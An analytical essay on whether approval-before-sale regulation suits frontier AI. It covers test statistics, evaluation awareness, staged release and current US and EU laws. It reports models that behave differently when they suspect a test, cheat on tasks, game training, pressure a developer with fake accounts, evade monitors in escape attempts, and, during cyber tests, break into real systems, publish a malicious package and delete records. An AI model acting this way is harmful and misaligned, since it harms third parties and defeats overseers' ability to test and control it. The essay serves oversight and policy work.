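Under most of these proposals, no company could sell an advanced model until a regulator had accepted its safety test results. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes an early supporter, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and make them pass specific tests before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) looks to the FDA for ways to oversee foundation models. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that voluntary commitments are not enough because companies have already broken some.

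The United States has since adopted a voluntary arrangement that resembles approval. According to the trade publication Forkast, the government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June 2026, under a framework that gives officials access to new models for safety testing.

A good argument for approval before sale is that it gives companies a reason to find out what their products do. According to the AI Now Institute, project adviser Amy Kapczynski observed that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies do the research. AI developers might likewise investigate their models more thoroughly if they had to do so before selling them. The regulator also has the most influence before the sale. The institute found that the FDA is much less able to act once a drug is on the market, and less successful when it tries.

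Even so, the AI Now Institute calls an FDA for AI a "blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It thinks the FDA's approach suits finished applications, because someone can check whether a product with a stated use is safe and effective. Nobody can identify all the possible harms of the underlying general-purpose model in advance, and the institute suggests that regulators might learn more from how financial authorities handle risks to the whole banking system.

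The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell reach a similar conclusion in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as government licensing that depends on the results of required experiments. They doubt that a simple version would suit the most advanced models, because the product is hard to define, nobody can estimate the probability of some harms, and those harms can spread to people who never used the product. Many companies are also involved in building and running a single AI system. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these problems.

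Opponents of licensing, such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, warn that it would lead to technological stagnation. Critics of the FDA have long complained about delay, and long trials would be a greater problem for AI. The trial that exposed the dangers of Vioxx was meant to last three years, and an AI developer would probably replace a model several times in that time. A regulator of AI would have to rely on tests that take weeks or months, which could not reveal harms that take longer to appear.

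### How approval could work

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a detailed approval scheme based mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Before training, the developer tells the regulator what it plans to build, how capable it expects the model to become, and how it will keep the model secure. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer plans an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passes, the regulator states the conditions for releasing it and what the developer must do afterwards.

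The scheme begins this early because a developer can do harm with a model it has not yet sold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, which a rule about sales would not have covered.

*Certified Safe* gives some good reasons to think general-purpose models could be approved by trial. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so the regulator would have few to examine, and developers mostly follow the same steps, so one procedure could work for all of them. The paper also acknowledges that someone would have to write a complete list of requirements and devise experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Drug agencies can rely on an established method, the randomised trial, for much of this, but it is less obvious what a trial of a general-purpose model would measure.

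### The dose, the patient and the outcome

In a drug trial, researchers set each patient's dose. The nearest equivalent for a model is how heavily people use it, including how often they repeat a request and how many copies they run at once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that a request the model nearly always refuses can succeed if someone repeats it often enough. If a request works once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal, but a user who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting an answer.

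The people a trial should study are harder to identify for an AI system than for a drug. People who take a medicine usually get both the benefit and the side effects, but the AI Now Institute points out that the users of an AI system are often not the people it affects. For example, an employer might buy a tool to screen job applications, and the tool might wrongly reject some applicants. If a trial followed only the employers, its results might look excellent because they left out the harm to those applicants.

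Choosing which outcome to measure is also a problem. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, each with its own benefits and harms. The AI Now Institute adds that policymakers have paid much more attention to AI's harms than to whether the products work, and regulators can't weigh harms against benefits without evidence of the benefits.

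Randomised trials can still answer narrower questions. Researchers could give half the doctors in a hospital access to a model and compare their diagnoses with those of the other half. They could also test for one kind of misuse by giving some novices a model and others only a search engine, then asking both groups to complete a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a weapon. Comparing the results would show how much the model helps, which a test without a control group cannot show. But each trial covers only one use, and there is no control group for effects on society as a whole.

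The results would also apply only to the version tested, with the tools it had then. A drug keeps the same molecule for as long as it is on sale, but a chatbot that was harmless in conversation may become dangerous when a customer connects it to the internet and a bank account. The regulator could require new tests after each important change, as the FDA does for AI devices when a change falls outside an agreed plan. Repeating a set of test conversations costs far less than another drug trial because it needs no patients.

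### A clean test and a billion conversations

Cheap tests reduce the sampling problem but do not remove it, because popular models have so many users. Jones and colleagues note that tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while companies' models handle billions a day. The table applies the rule of three to a model with a billion conversations a day.

| Test conversations, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the test (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate |
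|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A model with a perfect score in 100,000 test conversations could therefore still fail up to 30,000 times a day, though the true number may be much lower. But a model that fails once in a million conversations would pass the test about nine times out of ten, and would then fail about 1,000 times a day. That would hardly matter if the failures were wrong film recommendations, but it would be a disaster if they were usable recipes for a nerve agent.

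The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent. If testers wrote 100 requests and had software reword each one 1,000 times, a cautious analyst would count 100 tests instead of 100,000. The upper limit would then rise to 3 in 100, or 30 million failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the grading catches every failure. Software usually does the grading, and if it missed half the failures, the limit would double from 30,000 to 60,000 failures a day.

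The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the test resembles real use. Testers often choose requests that are likely to cause trouble, which helps them find weaknesses but is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users will run into them. A random sample of ordinary conversations gives a better estimate but can miss weaknesses, because it contains few determined attackers. If an attacker finds a request that gets past the safeguards and posts it online, others can copy it, and the failure rate can change overnight even though the model hasn't.

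### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Testers can learn more from each request if they measure how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues do this by estimating the probability that a request produces a harmful answer. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of producing such an answer would nearly always pass an ordinary test, but it is much more worrying than a request with a one in a billion chance.

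They then look at the riskiest requests in the test. Let $p_n$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large $n$, it often follows the pattern

$$-\ln p_n \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest requests. Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of $-\ln p_n$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of what it was. If it falls by the same proportion each time $n$ grows tenfold, one request in 10,000 will have a chance of at least about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 a chance of at least about 1 in 60. The testers can thus forecast a serious weakness without having seen a single harmful answer.

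To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts from small samples with the remaining requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest request among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried, they came that close 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. The errors tended to be on the cautious side, with the method underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

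This improves on counting failures, but it does not close the gap between testing and deployment. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give away the same information in many different words. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while going from 100,000 tests to a billion conversations is a ten-thousandfold increase. Above all, Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as those in the test, but attackers have a strong incentive to send different ones.

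### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make the test more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way and compared the results with their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

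For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results. Across several releases, when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts, covers only some types of misbehaviour. For those, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, while replaying conversations did so 92% of the time. Forecasts of the rates themselves were generally within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

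The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training process. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that did not respond as they would have for a user. Better engineering could reduce these errors.

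Such forecasts could be useful to a regulator, especially since outsiders could check a company's figures: Williams and colleagues also obtained informative results from public collections of conversations. However, the method can detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occur in more than about 3 conversations in 100,000. At a billion conversations a day, about 30,000 daily failures could again go undetected. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use an ability that the earlier model lacked.

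### When the product can recognise the test

Blinding in a drug trial keeps people's expectations from affecting the result. Unlike a drug, a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested and respond to them, so testers would have to blind the model as well as the people.

They are having little success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being evaluated, but a drug reviewer would be concerned if 96% of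 patients in a trial wondered aloud whether they had the placebo. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000 when it takes the conversation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations, testers will find 4 failures per 100,000 conversations. If it suspects a test in only 4% of real conversations, users will see 96 failures per 100,000, which is 24 times the rate found in testing.

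Testers can remove obvious clues, such as invented company names and unusually tidy files. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones, and far less often than in traditional tests. A test of whether an AI agent would do something catastrophic is harder to disguise, because a responsible tester has to make sure the agent can't actually do it. A sufficiently capable model could look for a way to do real damage, and behave badly only once it had found one.

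### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Suspicion matters because several experiments show that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, though the effect varies a good deal.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, describes the most direct evidence. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed signs of test awareness from models' reasoning, and less common when they added such signs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers strengthened or weakened test awareness inside several models. The models' behaviour changed, but by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions.

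Newer models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its pseudonymous author calls very tentative. Two Claude models were given a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it.

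OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a different pattern. It compared how six models dealt with warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model misidentifies the test's purpose.

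A regulator could correct for a bias of known size, but nobody knows the size for a new model. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge found evidence inside the model that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

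In a test that AISI ran in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test. The result is good news for the public only if the models improved because of training.

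### When the trial does harm

Drug trials can injure participants, so researchers start with low doses and obtain consent. Tests of AI agents can harm people who don't know about the test and so haven't consented to it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is standard when measuring what a model can do.

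The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. A third model broke into outside systems but stopped when it realised they were real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

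Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers usually worry that a model will recognize a realistic test and behave better than it would in real use, but in this case the model treated a real situation as a test and behaved worse.

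Anthropic's earlier audits had not shown that its models might behave this badly. Its later reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case was more informative. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do in the real world.

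These incidents were rare. In its first review, Anthropic found three among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. But a regulator who wants evidence about rare failures has to ask for many runs, and each one could cause another accident if the barriers are weak.

Stronger barriers reduce that risk but make tests a little less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that after the incident with the fake accounts, the institute paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. These precautions may make tests easier for a model to recognise, but other testers should probably copy them.

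### Staged release and monitoring

If pre-release tests leave so much uncertainty, a developer can continue the trial by releasing the model to a few people first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that oversight should depend mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, with pre-release tests in a supporting role.

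Staged release can be very effective against failures that are common enough to see. Suppose the model that passed 100,000 test conversations actually fails in 3 out of 100,000. If the developer first releases it to 1% of users, it will fail about 300 times in the first day's 10 million conversations. The developer can then withdraw it, avoiding the other 29,700 failures that a full release would have caused that day. If instead ten days pass without a failure, the model will have completed 100 million conversations, and the upper limit on failures at full scale drops from 30,000 a day to 30.

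AI developers have some advantages over drug companies in monitoring and withdrawing their products. Most serious drug reactions go unreported, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can check every conversation automatically. It can also switch the model off within minutes, while a recalled medicine may stay in people's bathroom cabinets for years.

The results depend on who gets access first and what the monitors can see. Developers often start with trusted customers, who are the least likely to attempt a crime, so a first month with few incidents is weak evidence of what criminals will do later. Monitors also miss some harm because it happens after a user has left the conversation and acted on what the model wrote.

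Monitors can also miss failures. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's least secure simulated environment, 45% of the pre-release Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that had access only to its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would have reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

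### Harm that cannot be undone

Monitoring after release works by letting some harm happen and then preventing more of it. This was tolerable even for Vioxx, because each heart attack affected one patient and Merck could still protect the others by withdrawing the drug. Monitoring is a poor safeguard when the first serious failure could start an epidemic.

Suppose that one conversation in 10 billion leads to such an outcome. A limited release with 100 million conversations would have a 99% chance of passing without incident, and it could reveal the danger only by causing the epidemic. After the full release, with a billion conversations a day, the chance of a catastrophe within a week would be about 50%.

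Monitors can still help if less serious failures come first. A developer might notice that the model has started answering some questions about viruses that it should refuse, or that agents are testing the limits of their permissions, and act before anyone is hurt. Aviation authorities did something similar when they grounded Airbus A320s after one sudden drop in altitude. But a skilled attacker may need only one successful attempt, and a model that behaved well until it had a real opportunity to do harm would give no warning either.

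The developer must also be able to withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, other people can run copies on their own computers, and the developer cannot monitor those copies or switch them off.

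## What can a law require when the property itself cannot be checked?

A developer that can switch off a dangerous model may not want to, so it matters what the law can make it do. A law that said only "the model must be safe" would be very hard to enforce before an accident, because no inspector could tell whether the developer was obeying it. "Drive safely" is also hard to enforce, so legislators add speed limits, which police can check with a radar gun. A speed limit is a proxy, meaning a duty that officials can check when they can't check the property itself.

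### What inspectors check in the older regimes

Aviation rules state a safety level, but nobody can measure whether software meets it. The manufacturer and the authority therefore agree beforehand on a means of compliance, usually DO-178C, and the authority checks whether the manufacturer followed it. If the tests of a level A program never exercised one of its conditions, the authority can refuse approval without arguing that the aircraft would crash.

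A nuclear licence turns engineering rules and calculations into limits that an inspector can check against a logbook. Suppose the calculations support leaving a backup generator out of service for up to 14 days. If it is still out of service on day 15, the owner has to shut the reactor down, whatever the true accident frequency is.

Drug law bars the sale of a new medicine until the company has produced a specified kind of evidence. If a company sells one without approval, officials can act even if they haven't shown that the medicine harmed anyone.

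| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden of proof | Manufacturer or airline | Plant operator | Drug company |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | Aviation authority | Nuclear regulator | Drug agency, for each medicine and use |
| Who may inspect | Aviation authority | Nuclear regulator | Drug agency |
| What can follow a breach | Fines, grounding, loss of the certificate | Fines, shutdown, loss of the licence | Seizure, prosecution, loss of approval |

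Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares these three industries and the food industry with AI. In all four industries, the state sets an acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they stay within it. All companies of the same type in a country face the same rules, and officials keep checking after the product is in use.

### Thresholds that nobody can measure

The four industries use numbers to very different degrees. According to Behrens and Özcan, the American limit for core damage is one in 10,000 reactor-years, and the French limit is ten times stricter. British regulators rely less on fixed limits and expect an operator to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Drug agencies in Denmark and Japan weigh each medicine's benefits against its harms. Food regulators set maximum levels for pesticide residues.

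A laboratory can measure the pesticide on a tomato to check it against a residue limit, but an inspector checking a reactor against a core damage limit can only review the calculation. Behrens and Özcan describe the American core damage limit as something operators must demonstrate, but in practice the NRC uses it mostly as a benchmark, and inspectors enforce the limits in the licence. Writing "less than one catastrophe in a million years" into an AI law would therefore not make the law much easier to enforce.

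Such a number would still record a public decision about how much risk to accept. Behrens and Özcan stress that this decision is a value judgement, which no calculation can settle. British officials, for example, compared the risks of nuclear plants with everyday risks that people already accept, such as traffic accidents.

Behrens and Özcan reviewed AI in late 2024 and found the usual roles reversed, because developers chose their own thresholds and did not have to demonstrate safety before release. The thresholds also differed between developers. If a model could help a science student create a pathogen, Anthropic's policy called for halting development, while OpenAI's would have stopped only the model's release. Several governments have since passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, but most of these laws let developers choose the threshold.

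### State laws that enforce a company's own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

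The law requires the framework to describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not specify where they should be. Developers have a reason to promise little, because missing a strict threshold breaks the law even though setting a lax one would not. Two other duties partly offset this incentive. The developer must publish and justify any material change to the framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

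The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue for a year.

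New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have required developers to reach a level of safety, though courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The governor and legislature then agreed on a version much closer to California's law.

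Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

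The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which mainly means whether it adequately described its approach and followed it. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test each model on 500 dangerous requests and release only models that refuse at least 95% of them. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and counted correctly. A model that helped with 25 of the 500 requests would pass, and the auditor would not have to say whether 25 was too many.

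Another part of the Illinois bill looks more like a licence. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. The developer does not have to show that the model is safe, but legislators could later make evidence of safety a condition of the filing.

Penalties in Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists missing reports, false statements and skipped audits among the punishable breaches. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that private citizens cannot sue under either the Illinois or the New York law, so enforcement depends on officials.

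### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a safety level. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the Act treats risky uses, such as screening job applicants, separately from general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk by default if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its provider must assess and mitigate those risks, as well as describe how it does so.

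The EU AI Act does not say how much risk may remain. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, offers providers one way to comply, much as DO-178C does for aircraft software. A provider that signs the safety chapter writes down its criteria for accepting risk and commits not to go ahead with a model that fails them. It also sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A provider that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act.

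The provider therefore proposes how much risk is acceptable, as in California, but a regulator can challenge the proposal. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation in California. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Unlike a drug company, the provider does not need permission before it starts selling.

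### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord has four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

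The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on time, wait two years for the report and still meet every deadline.

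The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Khlaaf objected to this standard because a model can do what its makers want and still cause harm. The accord still has some practical value because it should put auditors inside all six companies a year before Illinois requires them.

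| Rule | What the developer has to show | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who may inspect | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | That it published a framework and followed it | Developer | No required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, from 2027 | Developer | No required audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with an auditor's report from 2028 | Developer | Independent auditor, every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
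| EU AI Act and code | That it assessed and mitigated systemic risk | Developer proposes, Commission can challenge | Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, restriction or recall |
| White House accord | That it has controls, auditors and board oversight | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer | No legal penalty |

Kierans and colleagues argue that American judges may treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, but that following common practice isn't always a defence. In a 1932 case, the court found a tugboat owner negligent for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer that left out a cheap and effective safeguard might lose for the same reason.

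Negligence law enforces a safety level, but only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to the developer. It is also a weak deterrent against disasters that would cost more than the company could pay.

### Do checkable duties reward paperwork?

Critics of proxies argue that companies will concentrate on whatever officials check. If auditors ask whether a company followed its framework, they say, the company will write one that is easy to follow and hire people who are good at keeping records. Engineers who could have been looking for dangerous behaviour will fill in forms instead.

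Japan's nuclear industry offers some support for this objection. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems persisted even though the formal procedures were in order. For example, TEPCO failed to act on its own tsunami calculation.

A proxy does less damage the more closely it tracks safety. A test that exercises every line of a flight program will find some real errors, even if the company runs it only to satisfy the authority. Following a published framework, by contrast, makes the model safer if the framework's tests are good but mostly produces records if they are poor.

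Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes audits as a move from documenting processes to showing that they operate as intended. Such audits answer part of the objection, because an auditor can catch a company that describes tests it never ran. But the auditor could still approve a company that runs a useless test exactly as described.

Defenders of the new laws can reply that the older regimes also started with weak proxies. The American drug law of 1906 mainly banned false labels and did not require companies to test medicines before selling them. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide" and killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize the product because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 and evidence of effectiveness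 in 1962, after thalidomide. In 2007, after Vioxx, it gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale.

California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk looks much like the 1906 drug law. Behrens and Özcan found the same delay elsewhere. For example, the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams only in 1978, after several failures, including the Teton Dam's collapse in 1976. On this view, the state laws are a normal beginning, and comparing them with drug law after a century of revision would be unfair.

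### What made tightening possible

An accident leads to a stricter law only if somebody finds out what happened, understands it well enough to write a better rule, and has the power to impose that rule on companies that would prefer the old one. So far, AI law only partly provides these conditions.

Aviation investigators act on incidents in which nobody died. The A320 recall of 2025, for example, followed a single incident with minor injuries. California's definition of a reportable AI incident is much narrower, because legislators limited several categories to events that cause actual harm. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

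As far as is known, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured no one, so OpenAI could probably have argued that California's law did not require a report. METR investigated the attack and published its findings, but the law did not require an independent investigation. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts California's 15-day reporting deadline with the 72 hours that Illinois and New York allow, but a duty to report near misses would be more useful for learning than a shorter deadline.

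Engineers at one manufacturer can also read the public report on another manufacturer's accident. By contrast, reports to California and Illinois are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality protects security details and may encourage honest reporting, but other developers could learn little from a summary that leaves out how the failure happened.

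Expert staff matter because a regulator without them has to accept the company's explanation. Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because she recognised that its safety data were inadequate. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to emergency management offices, which mostly deal with fires, floods and storms. Illinois relies on auditors for technical knowledge and requires them to have worked with people who understand frontier model safety.

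Even experts need enough time to test a model. Behrens and Özcan report that an outside group assessing OpenAI's o1 did not have time to complete its tests. An annual audit gives the auditor longer, but a model released in February might not be audited until November.

The older regulators can also stop a product's use. They can ground an aircraft, shut down a reactor or withdraw a drug, which gives the company a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. Britain's nuclear regulator can revoke a licence and keep the plant closed until it accepts a new safety case. In AI, only the European Commission has a similar power. The three American state laws do not create an operating licence that officials could suspend when a model turns out to be dangerous.

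These powers help only if a regulator is willing to use them. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. Japan's nuclear regulator could have demanded better flood defences, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced it with a more independent body in 2012.

Auditors paid by the companies they examine face a milder version of this problem. Under the Illinois rules, a developer cannot reward a favourable report directly, but it can choose a more lenient auditor the following year. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee such auditors. They would then have a reason to worry about the regulator's opinion as well as the client's.

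The history of drug law is therefore only partly reassuring. A weak proxy can develop into a strong rule, but it took 56 years and several disasters to move from requiring honest labels to requiring evidence of effectiveness. Throughout that period, the FDA or its predecessor had chemists and inspectors who could find out what a product contained.

California and Illinois have made small provisions for revising their laws without waiting for a disaster. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. This is useful because the definition uses computing power as a proxy for danger, and a developer that learns to train more efficiently could build a dangerous model below the threshold. The recommendations concern which companies and models the law covers, but not what developers must do. Illinois's annual reports,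 which start in 2029, may recommend changes to any part of its law.
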